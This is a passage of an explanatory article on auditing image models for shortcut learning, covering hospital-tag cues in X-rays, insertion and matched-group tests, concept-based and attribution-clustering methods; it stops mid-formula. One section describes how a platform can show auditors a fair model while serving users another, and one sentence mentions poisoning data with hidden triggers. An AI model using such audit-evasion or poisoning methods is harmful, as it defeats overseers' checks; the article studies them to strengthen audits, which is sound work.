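# Finding unjustified assumptions in trained models, with and without domain knowledge

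## Shortcuts, and what makes a model's assumption unjustified

A machine-learning model turns inputs such as images, sentences or recordings into answers, using patterns it learned from example data. Some of these patterns are not properly relevant to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), lists image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag, sentiment classifiers that relied on the distribution of stop-words (words like "the" and "of"), and models in sheet-metal manufacturing that judged product quality by production speed instead of the relevant forces on the metal. Models like these can score well in testing and then fail in use. Auditing a model for such faults means finding out which features its answers depend on and deciding which of those it has no good reason to use.

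In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to read bone age from X-rays of the hand. The images came from a 2017 challenge of the Radiological Society of North America, with 12,282 for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for testing, in five classes from infancy to post-puberty. The researchers added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to every training image in the pre-puberty class, and the model learned to predict "pre-puberty" from the tag. A radiologist ignores the tag and looks at the finger joints, the wrist and the two bones of the forearm.

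Adebayo and colleagues planted their tag to test detection methods against a known answer, but similar marks also occur in ordinary data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Bell and Wang (2024) recount in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that Zech and colleagues' network learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped the network predict how common the disease was.

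### From correlation to shortcut

Steinmann and colleagues define a feature as any property of an input, from a raw pixel to an attribute such as the colour of a bird's wing. A task $T: F_{\text{input}} \to F_{\text{target}}$ maps one set of features to another, with no overlap. For the hand X-rays, $F_{\text{input}}$ contains everything visible on the film, including the bones and the tag, and $F_{\text{target}}$ is the age class. A function $c(f_i, f_j)$ measures how strongly two features are correlated in the dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1.

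The definition of a shortcut depends on somebody first marking a subset $F_{\text{relevant}}$ of $F_{\text{input}}$, which contains the features relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any input feature outside that subset is a *spurious correlation*. A model that bases its decisions on one has learned a *shortcut*, and the feature it uses (here, the tag) is the *cue*.

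This definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation, though researchers disagree on this point. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious correlation as one involving an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one. The tag supports their objection, because if every pre-puberty film carries it and no other film does, it predicts that class without error despite having nothing to do with bones.

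Spurious correlations have two origins. $P_{\text{gt}}(x)$ is the distribution of observations in the world, and $P(x)$ is the distorted version of it that a dataset samples. A *world-induced* correlation already exists in $P_{\text{gt}}$. For example, waterbirds spend more of their time on water. A *sampling-induced* correlation, such as the one involving the hospital tag, exists only in $P$, because of how people collected or altered the data. It can be accidental, as it would be if a children's clinic stamped its own films and supplied most of the younger hands, or deliberate, as when an attacker poisons training data so that a hidden trigger controls the output. Better sampling can remove sampling-induced correlations, but even a perfect sample of the world would reproduce world-induced ones.

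Nothing in ordinary training keeps a model from relying on the tag. The procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels, and infinitely many functions match any fixed set of examples. Training tends to find the ones that are easier to learn or whose features are less noisy, and a crisp printed tag is presumably both easier to learn and less noisy than the gradual growth of bone. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tracked this in a network trained on coloured handwritten digits, which learned the colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit itself only later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose true target is an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two conditions holds), in data that also contain a simple linear correlate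 of the label. It proves that the spurious feature inevitably dominates when that correlation is as strong as it can be. A network that reads X-rays is much more complicated, so the proof is at most suggestive there.

### Why a held-out test set misses the fault

Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. This held-out set can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but not that it relies on the tag, if the held-out X-rays come from the same $P(x)$ and carry the tag in the same pattern. A model that recognises pre-puberty by a perfectly correlated tag makes no mistakes on that class, even if the test set is ten times as large. An X-ray on which the tag and the bones disagree would reveal the shortcut, but the held-out set contains none.

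*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states the condition formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. Under the training distribution, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but under the deployment distribution it carries none. A held-out set is also sampled from the training distribution, so a model that uses the extra information scores better on it than one that doesn't.

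This effect can be large. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) used coloured digits whose label agreed with their shape 75% of the time and with their colour 85%. An ordinary classifier reached 86.4% accuracy on the training data, and one that could use only shape reached 75.2%. On a test set where colour agreed with the label 10% of the time, the ordinary classifier got 14.5% and the shape-only classifier got 72.1%. Comparing their accuracy on data like the training data would therefore have favoured the classifier that did much worse on the test set.

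Psychologists know the pattern from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums. A commission of thirteen people concluded that there was no trick. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when it could not.

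Testing a model on data from another source is the machine-learning equivalent of Pfungst's blinders. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were accurate on images from sources they had seen in training but poor on images from other sources, because a network can rely on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned. But outside data reveal only the correlations that fail in those data. The bone-age model would pass a test at a second hospital that also tags its younger patients' films, and a world-induced correlation may hold in every hospital. Bell and Wang add that researchers seldom specify *which* other distributions a model ought to handle. No model can handle all of them, since every correlation fails in some distribution.

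### Correlation, reliance and justification

An auditor who suspects the tag has to establish three separate things. The first is whether the tag is correlated with the label, which the auditor can check by counting the tagged films in each class. The second is whether the model relies on the tag, meaning that its output changes when the tag changes and everything else stays fixed. Testing this takes an experiment on the model, such as adding the tag to an untagged X-ray of an older hand and checking whether the answer changes to "pre-puberty". The third, if the model does rely on the tag, is whether that reliance is wrong.

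A model may ignore a cue that is present in its training data, and an auditor who reports that the model relies on it has raised a *false alarm*. A model may also rely on a cue for good reason. Its reliance is an *unjustified assumption* when the task, as its owners intend it, gives no reason to use the cue.

The data and the model are not enough to settle that last point, as the running example of Steinmann and colleagues shows. In a set of photographs, every waterbird has water behind it and every landbird has land, and a classifier answers "water" or "land" from the background. If its owners want to know the kind of bird, the classifier is faulty, because it will misclassify a duck in a meadow. If they want to know the habitat, it is sound, and a classifier that used the bird's feet would be faulty. The photographs, labels, weights and outputs are the same in both cases, so measuring them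 cannot recover $F_{\text{relevant}}$, which is the only thing that differs.

If a collection contains a few photographs of waterbirds on land, their labels show which task was intended. But whoever wrote those labels had to know the task, so this still relies on task knowledge, supplied when the photographs were labelled.

Another way out would be to borrow the definition used in statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. That definition needs no owners and no intentions, but it convicts correlations that may be perfectly serviceable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight: the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, neither causes the other, and a model that predicted tides from brightness might still do reasonably well. In their survey of 287 machine-learning papers, just 12 appealed to causation. The others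 judged by different standards, often several at once:

| Standard: a model should use correlations that ... | Papers |
|---|---|
| generalise to unseen data | 126 |
| are relevant to the task | 104 |
| do no social or ethical harm | 80 |
| a human would use for the same task | 53 |

The hospital tag is an easy case because it fails on all of these counts. A harder case is a photograph that Bell and Wang take from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 possible labels. It shows a person holding up a tench, a kind of fish, and the correct label is "tench". The person counts as irrelevant because "angler" is not one of the possible labels, but the same pixels would be relevant if it were.

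More formal definitions still depend on knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues say the field lacks a unified definition and propose one in which a feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model errs more in the first feature's direction on inputs where the two conflict. But to count errors, they assume a true label for every possible input, including the duck in the meadow, and someone who knows the task has to provide it. Adebayo and colleagues say outright that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to rule that a signal is spurious.

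An advantage of judging a model's assumptions by its owners' intended task is that reviewers can ask the owners what they intended. However, a cue that the owners fully intend to use counts as justified even if it does harm, so reviewers have to assess harmfulness separately.

### A formal counterpart

Lin and colleagues proved something close to the bird argument while studying a different question, whether an algorithm can learn to use only dependable features without being told which they are. In their set-up, the data come from several environments, such as hospitals or years, mixed together with no record of which example came from where. A structural causal model (a graph of which variables directly cause which) generates the data. The label $Y$ depends on *invariant* features $X_v$ plus independent noise. The invariant features are the direct causes of $Y$, because the probability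 of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. Spurious features $X_s$ also correlate with $Y$, but the link changes from one environment to the next.

Their counterexample needs only two yes-or-no features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time. The mixed data look like this:

| Features that agree with $Y$ | Probability |
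|---|---|
| both | 0.6375 |
| only $X_1$ | 0.1125 |
| only $X_2$ | 0.2125 |
| neither | 0.0375 |

Two different processes produce exactly these numbers. In the first, $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $Y$ copies it 75% of the time. $X_2$ then copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, an average of 0.85. Here $X_1$ is invariant and $X_2$ is spurious. In the second, $X_2$ is the coin flip, $Y$ copies it 85% of the time, and $X_1$ copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the other, an average of 0.75. Now $X_2$ is invariant and $X_1$ is spurious. Both processes give $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ for the first row, and the other rows also match. More data would not tell the processes apart, because their distributions are the same. Theorem 1 shows that for any distribution of inputs and labels that such a process generates, another process yields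 the same distribution with different invariant features, some of which are spurious in the original.

Lin and colleagues then built both histories from coloured digits, with shape as the invariant feature in one and colour in the other. EIIL, a method that infers the environments using a first, biased model, scored 67.2% on the test set where shape was invariant and 17.8% where colour was. Ordinary training showed the reverse pattern, scoring 14.5% and 80.1%. Only a method that received the true environment labels did reasonably well on both (66.4% and 84.7%). A method without those labels has to rely on a built-in assumption about what spurious features look like, and an assumption that suits one history fails in the other.

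The remedy they propose is an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place of recording, from which an algorithm can work out useful groupings. Write $H(Y \mid A)$ for the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $A$ is known. $Z$ has to meet two conditions:

- For every grouping $\rho(Z)$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Given the invariant features, knowing the group adds nothing.
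- For each spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is some grouping for which $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0$. Some way of splitting the data makes its link to the label visibly unstable.

The proof also assumes that the model family can come close to the best possible prediction, that adding a feature never cancels the penalty on a spurious one, and that every feature carries information about $Y$ that the others do not. It covers feature selection and linear feature learning but not general nonlinear feature extractors, so it gives no guarantee for most deep networks. A grouping that encodes the labels, or the input-label pairs themselves, violates the first condition. The extra information has to come from outside these pairs, and choosing it takes prior knowledge of how $Z$ and $Y$ are connected. For the hand X-rays, the hospital's name might work, provided that some hospitals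 use the tag differently from others and all of them grade bones alike.

This strongly supports the claim that data alone cannot separate good cues from bad ones. It does not prove that calling an assumption unjustified requires task knowledge, because Lin and colleagues judge cues by whether they cause the label rather than by what the model's owners intend, and the two can disagree. Bone age is read from the bones, so the bones cause the label and count as invariant. If the target were the child's age in years, age would affect the bones instead, and the strict definition would no longer count them as invariant, though any owner would still want the model to use them.

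### Two routes to a suspicion

Every audit needs task knowledge, but auditors apply it at different stages. In a *domain-dependent audit*, the auditor first uses knowledge of the field to write down cues or rules, such as that hospital tags must not affect bone-age predictions, and then tests the model against each. In an *open search*, the auditor names no cue beforehand and looks for anomalies in the model's errors, explanations or internals, sometimes by comparing the model with a *reference model*, a similar model believed to be free of the fault. Someone who knows the field then judges the anomalies.

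An open search still depends on some prior knowledge. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, observed that every existing method for detecting spurious patterns relied on human knowledge, either directly or written into the algorithm. Their own method relies on the model's developer to confirm its candidates. Many of the automatic methods that Steinmann and colleagues review assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than relevant features, or that the data contain a minority of examples without the cue. The second assumption fails when the tag is on every pre-puberty film.

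Three tools recur in this work. An *attribution map* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest version takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and for the faulty bone-age model, the pixels in the tag should score highly. A *concept direction* is a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a recognisable feature. To find one for the tag, an auditor collects images with and without it, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. The auditor then measures how much the "pre-puberty" score rises along that direction. A *slice* is a group of inputs with a shared property on which the model does worse than average, such as X-rays of older hands that carry the tag.

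## Auditing a model against a list of domain facts

A domain-dependent audit starts with a written list of the cues the task permits and those it forbids, with the source of each judgement. The auditor obtains inputs with and without each cue, then chooses a test and a threshold, which is the score that will count as reliance. The auditor has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because someone who has seen the scores can pick a threshold that lets almost any model pass. The auditor then reports the result for every cue tested, the number of inputs behind it, and any listed cues they could not test.

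For the bone-age model, a list might begin like this:

| Feature | Status | Source of the judgement | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger joints, wrist, forearm bones | permitted | radiologists' practice | concept test |
| Hospital tag | forbidden | radiologists' practice | insertion |
| Scanner model | forbidden | hospital records of which ages each scanner serves | matched groups |
| Child's sex | undecided | the model's owners | matched groups |

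The choice of test depends mostly on whether the auditor can change the cue in an existing input. An auditor can paste a tag onto an X-ray with image-editing software but can't change which scanner took it. Long lists of cues also make false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests 20 harmless cues, each at the 5% significance level, should expect one false alarm on average, and so also has to report the number of cues tried.

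### Inserting the cue

Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance on their planted cues with a *spurious score*. To calculate it for the hospital tag, an auditor takes X-rays that lack the tag and that the model does not already assign to the pre-puberty class, adds the tag to each, and counts the share that move to pre-puberty. For a model $\theta$ with predictions $\hat{y}_\theta$, a cue $c$, and the class $j$ that the cue accompanied in training, the score is

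$$SC_{c,j}(\theta) = P\big[\hat{y}_\theta(x + c) = j \;\big|\; c \notin x,\ \hat{y}_\theta(x) \neq j\big],$$

where $x + c$ is the input with the cue added. The condition on the right matters. Most X-rays that the model already calls pre-puberty would keep that answer after the insertion, and counting them would inflate the score with predictions that had nothing to do with the tag.

As an invented example, suppose an auditor adds the tag to 200 such X-rays and the model changes its answer to pre-puberty on 178 of them. The score is 178/200 = 0.89, with a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.93 (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). If the threshold is 0.85, the score is above it but the lower end of the interval is below it, so the model does not clearly meet the threshold. The same rate on 400 X-rays would give an interval of about 0.86 to 0.92, which is entirely above the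 threshold. The model plainly relies on the tag in either case, and the smaller sample only leaves doubt about whether the model belongs in the category that begins at 0.85.

That threshold comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of three cues (a tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background). They called it "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class, which for bone age means fifteen scores. They needed two clearly separate groups of models for their experiments. A model that scores 0.4 belongs to neither group, yet it would misread two in five of these X-rays if someone stamped them. A hospital deciding whether to use a model should instead base its threshold on how often the cue will turn up in use and how much harm a wrong answer does.

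Inserting the tag directly tests whether the model relies on it, because nothing else changes, provided that the pasted tag looks like a real one. However, the score counts only changed answers. If the tag raises the model's probability for pre-puberty from 10% to 45% but another class is still the most probable, the score stays the same. An auditor who can see the probabilities should therefore also report how much they change.

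### Comparing matched groups

When a cue cannot be pasted in, the auditor can choose test cases so that the suspected variable no longer predicts the answer, and check whether the model stays accurate. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with a network trained to find hip fractures. They had 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and about 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Their list of suspected variables included five about the patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was marked "priority".

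They first checked whether the images contained this information. They used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Networks trained on the X-rays predicted all 19 variables better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner's model and 0.79 for priority orders. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, while the network given only the image reached 0.78. The fracture network could therefore have gained a lot from these variables, but these results did not yet show that it used them.

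To find out, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture X-rays in the test set and selected about as many non-fracture X-rays from patients with similar values on the suspected variables. They repeated this with longer and longer lists of variables:

| Test set | X-rays | AUC of the fracture network |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Fractures plus a random sample of the rest | 416 | 0.77 |
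| Matched on age and gender | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random sample is a control. It shows that a smaller test set, in which half the X-rays show fractures, does not by itself lower the AUC. After full matching, the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the patient and hospital variables were the main source of its predictions.

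Part of the drop may instead be due to differences between the patients. Those in the fully matched set were 74 years old on average, compared with 61 in the full test set, and 40% of their X-rays followed a recent fall, compared with 19%. Healthy hips in such patients may be harder to tell from broken ones, whatever features a model uses. One way to check is to apply the same procedure to a second model, as Badgeley and colleagues did with an earlier hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues. On that network's own test data, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Matching evidently does not lower every model's AUC, but the comparison is rough because Gale's data offered fewer variables to match on.

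Matching is also less specific than insertion. The fall from 0.67 to 0.52 came from balancing all the hospital variables at once, so it does not show how much the scanner, the department, and the priority flag each contributed. An auditor can also balance only recorded variables.

Deciding whether the list should forbid the patient variables is harder. Older people do break their hips more often, so a network that infers age from an X-ray to predict fractures is using a real correlation. But Badgeley and colleagues worried that a doctor who already knows the patient's age and history would count the same evidence twice if the network had used it too. They simulated such a doctor by combining the network's output with the patient data as if the two were independent. The combination reached an AUC of 0.84, while a single model trained on both reached 0.86. Owners might therefore permit age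 in a stand-alone screening tool but forbid it in a tool meant to give a second opinion on the bones.

### Testing for concepts inside the model

Some features, such as the ragged border of a mole, are hard to paste into an image and don't appear in hospital records. An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for them there.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It uses concept directions. The auditor can choose a concept after training, and the concept need not occupy a particular part of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether "woman" matters to a network that recognises doctors. No single patch of pixels stands for "woman", but an auditor can easily collect photographs of women to define the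 concept.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based tools, sets out the calculation. For the hospital tag, it goes as follows:

1. The auditor picks a layer $\ell$ of the network and finds the concept direction $v$ for the tag at that layer, using X-rays with and without it.
2. For each X-ray $x$ that the model assigns to pre-puberty, the auditor computes the sensitivity $S(x) = \nabla h(f_\ell(x)) \cdot v$. Here $f_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into a pre-puberty score. A positive value means that the score rises as the activations move towards "tag".
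3. The auditor averages $S(x)$ over those X-rays. (A common variant reports the share of them with a positive $S$.)
4. The auditor repeats the procedure with random images in place of the tagged ones, and uses a two-sided t-test to check whether the tag's result differs from theirs.

The comparison with random images is necessary because a linear classifier can find a direction that separates almost any two sets of images, and the class score will nearly always rise or fall slightly along it. Even a significant result depends on the examples. If most of the tagged X-rays came from one scanner, the direction may represent the scanner rather than the tagged feature.

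Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV could indicate a model's reliance on the tag and the stripes but did not reliably do so for the blurred background, even when they supplied blur as a concept. TCAV can also test only concepts that the auditor has thought to supply.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, tried to reduce that dependence. TCAV checks only whether the model responds to a given concept. SemanticLens compares each of the model's internal components (single neurons, in their experiments) with the whole list. It uses CLIP, a type of model that places images and text descriptions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together.

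For each neuron, SemanticLens retrieves the images that activate it most (about 30 were enough on ImageNet), crops them to the part that matters to the neuron, and averages their positions in the shared space. The result, $\vartheta_k$, represents what neuron $k$ responds to. The auditor describes each permitted and forbidden cue in words, and the same CLIP model gives every description a position too. The neuron's alignment with the forbidden cues is

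$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{s \,\in\, \text{forbidden}} \big[\cos(s, \vartheta_k) - \cos(s_0, \vartheta_k)\big],$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $s_0$ is the position of an empty description, which serves as a baseline. The same formula applied to the permitted cues gives $a_k^{\text{valid}}$. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributes to a given answer. Ideally, every neuron that contributes much has a positive $a^{\text{valid}}$ and a negative $a^{\text{spur}}$. A neuron that matches nothing on either list goes to a person for inspection, so the audit can turn up cues that nobody listed.

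Dreyer and colleagues audited a network that separates melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin lesions. They took the permitted cues from the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use as a guide (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving) and translated them into visible features such as a ragged border and a blue-white veil. The forbidden cues came from earlier papers and included hairs, plasters, rulers, red skin and pen marks. The network had neurons for several permitted cues, but also one for measurement scales, one for blue plasters and one for red skin. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", and rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

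They then tried two repairs. One was to remove the neurons linked to forbidden cues, 40 of the 512 in the layer. The other was to retrain the network after discarding images that contained the artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts at random onto the rest. Both raised accuracy on images without artefacts, and melanoma accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when they gave the images a reddish tint, the network with the neurons removed still lost over 20% accuracy on non-melanoma images. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

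Removing every neuron that matched a forbidden cue left most of the reliance in place, so the matching had missed some of the ways the cue affected the answer. The direction of the effect is also odd, because if red skin counts towards "other", reddening a non-melanoma image should help the network classify it correctly. The network may respond differently to an artificial tint than to naturally red skin. Either way, an auditor who looked only at the neuron scores would have misjudged how red affects this network.

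SemanticLens therefore includes a behavioural test. In an audit of a general image classifier's "ox" class, Dreyer and colleagues listed palm trees, carts and Indian people as forbidden cues and generated pictures of them without an ox. When each picture contained one cue, the network's "ox" scores were easy to distinguish from its scores for real oxen (AUC above 0.98). When pictures contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. Testing forbidden cues only one at a time can therefore miss their combined effect.

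### Knowing the attribute but not where it shows

Sometimes the auditor can name an attribute but not the visible cue that reveals it. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. A hospital may want to forbid a diagnostic model from using sex but have no specific feature to add to or remove from the images. Comparing accuracy between groups can show that something is wrong, but not which part of the image is responsible.

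*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a method for this situation, called OSCAR. It needs the attribute recorded for the training images, and it compares three networks: the network under audit, a reference model trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, and an attribute model trained to predict the attribute itself. If the audited network relies on sex, it should give weight to the same parts of the image as the attribute model, to a greater degree than the task alone explains.

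The comparison works like this:

1. Compute an attribution map for each network on each test image.
2. Divide the images into regions, average the attribution in each region, and rank the regions within each image.
3. Take each region's median rank across all images, which gives one profile per network.
4. Use linear regression to remove from the audited network's profile, and from the attribute model's, whatever the reference model's profile predicts.
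5. Correlate what remains of the two.

The final number is a partial correlation. With $z_r^{\text{audit}}$ and $z_r^{\text{attr}}$ as the standardised remainders for region $r$, it equals

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z_r^{\text{audit}}\, z_r^{\text{attr}},$$

so each region's product shows how much that region contributes, and plotting the products gives a map of where the suspected cue lies.

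Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on networks that they had deliberately biased. In a set of celebrity photographs, 4,975 of the 5,000 blond people were women and 4,975 of the 5,000 others were men. They built similar links between sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and between sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 in every case, and it followed the strength of the planted link. As they added more blond men and dark-haired women to the photographs, it fell and then turned negative. On the chest X-rays, it fell towards zero as the link weakened.

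They also trained a simple classifier to predict sex from the internal features of the chest X-ray networks. For one design, the classifier's AUC was 0.924 on the heavily biased network and 0.909 on the balanced one, even though the biased network did far worse on the group it served worst. An auditor who only checked whether a model contains information about a forbidden attribute would have found the two networks nearly identical.

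To check the maps, Achara and colleagues weakened the regions linked to sex inside the networks and strengthened those linked to the task. For one network trained on the photographs, accuracy on its worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, and for another from 17.2% to 38.0%. When they shuffled the first network's map, worst-group accuracy averaged 21.1%. This is good evidence that the maps located something those networks used. The evidence from the chest X-rays is weak, because the same treatment changed worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. They suggest that signs of sex in a chest X-ray are spread across the image, and that fluid does not always collect in the same place.

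OSCAR has limits that an auditor should report. It assumes the images are roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same thing in each. The reference model may also rely on the attribute. The correlation is evidence that the models attend to the same regions, which is weaker than showing that the answer changes with the attribute. The p-values come from shuffling the regions 10,000 times, but neighbouring regions of a smooth attribution map have similar values, so the p-values are probably too small.

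Another weakness is that one profile per network averages over all the images, when a network might use the jawline in some photographs and clothing in others. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues made the comparison separately for each image. Every image gets one map of regions tied to the attribute and one of regions tied to the task, and a clustering method sorts the pairs into eight recurring patterns. They tested this on five datasets and two kinds of network, again with planted links. In one pattern from the celebrity photographs, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people.

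The patterns also help an auditor decide which images to look at. Achara and colleagues learned each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors across datasets and networks.

They then covered parts of the images to test whether the maps had found what the networks used. On a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, covering the task regions lowered one network's accuracy by 26.5 points, while covering the attribute regions raised it by 1.3 points, which is consistent with the maps separating bird from background. On a set of tissue slides where the attribute was the hospital of origin, covering the attribute regions lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points and widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. A hospital's staining and scanning affect the whole slide,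 so there may be no separate region to cover. The reference model was also a poor standard in this case, since its own gap between groups was 28 points for one type of network, compared with 40 for the audited model.

The method handles one attribute at a time. Neither version will identify something the audited network relies on if the auditor has not recorded it.

### When the list is wrong, or the owners know it

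These tests assume that the list is right and that the model's owners are not working around it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies both assumptions in a related setting, where an auditor queries a platform to check that it treats two groups alike. The platform may answer the auditor with a model $h_m$ that differs from the model $h_p$ its users get. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of fair models, those that give favourable answers to both groups at the same rate. The *auditor prior* $\mathcal{H}_a$ is the set of models that the auditor can reasonably expect, given what it knows about the task. The auditor judges the platform fair if $h_m$ is in $\mathcal{F}$, and honest if $h_m$ is in $\mathcal{H}_a$.

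Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a platform that knows $\mathcal{H}_a$ can always pass the audit. The set $\mathcal{H}_a$ must contain a fair model, because otherwise the auditor would know in advance that every plausible model was unfair and would not need an audit. The platform can use that fair model to answer the auditor, whatever model it uses for its users.

The auditor's defence is to keep the knowledge private, for example as a set of labelled examples $D_a$ that the platform has never seen. The prior then contains every model whose error on those examples is below some threshold $\tau$. A platform that changes its answers to look fair will tend to get some of the examples wrong, and too many errors will reveal the manipulation. How well this works depends on $\delta$, the distance between the auditor's labels and the nearest set of fair answers. Detection is impossible when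 $\delta$ is zero, which means the labels are themselves perfectly fair, and certain when $\delta$ equals $\tau$. Both results assume that every model in the prior is equally likely.

In experiments on celebrity photographs and US census data, platforms could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the number of queries to 5,000 prevented this in only one of the four cases shown, which was predicting whether a person was smiling. Good models all do well on that task, so the auditor could set a strict threshold. On harder tasks, even honest platforms' models make more errors, so a dishonest platform can make more errors without being detected.

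The analysis depends on the assumption that the prior is correct, meaning that $h_p$ always belongs to $\mathcal{H}_a$. This assumption protects an honest platform from accusation. If the auditor's examples come from a different population or are mislabeled, an honest platform may look dishonest. Raising $\tau$ makes this less likely but makes dishonest platforms harder to detect.

A list of cues can go wrong in much the same way. If it includes a cue the task needs, a sound model fails the audit. If it omits a cue, a model passes however heavily it relies on that cue. Owners who have seen the list can also train the model to ignore exactly those cues. For honest owners this is partly the purpose of an audit, and Dreyer and colleagues did it by retraining on pasted rulers and plasters. After such training, though, a pass on the listed cues gives little reason to think that the model ignores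 others.

The theorem concerns fairness and platforms that give auditors special answers, so it applies to shortcuts only by analogy. The analogy suggests telling the owners what kinds of cue the audit covers, but keeping the test images and some of the specific cues private. If the auditor has the model's weights and can verify that they are the ones in use, the owners can't give special answers, but they can still train the model to pass a list they have seen.

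## Searching for unexpected patterns in explanations

An auditor who doubts that a list of cues is complete can look for oddities in the model's explanations. An attribution map for a hand X-ray might highlight a corner of the film that contains no bone, which would point to a possible cue that wasn't on the list. But there may be too many maps to inspect them all. If one X-ray in fifty carries the cue, an auditor who looks at twenty maps chosen at random will miss it about two times out of three.

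*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) proposed grouping the maps by computer first, so that a person has only a few groups to inspect. The method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), assumes that maps are similar for images on which the model uses the same feature and different when it uses different features.

### Sorting the maps into clusters

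For the pre-puberty class of the bone-age model, the procedure would go like this:

1. Compute an attribution map for every X-ray in the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and works back through the network. Each neuron divides its share of the output among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the pixel scores add up to the output.
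2. Shrink the maps to one small size, which speeds up the comparison and removes fine differences.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which every map is a point and the link between two maps has a weight that says how alike they are.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points hang together.
5. Put the eigenvalues in order, smallest first, and find the largest jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of clusters.
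6. Have a person inspect the maps and X-rays in each cluster.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write the Laplacian as

$$L = I - D^{-1}S,$$

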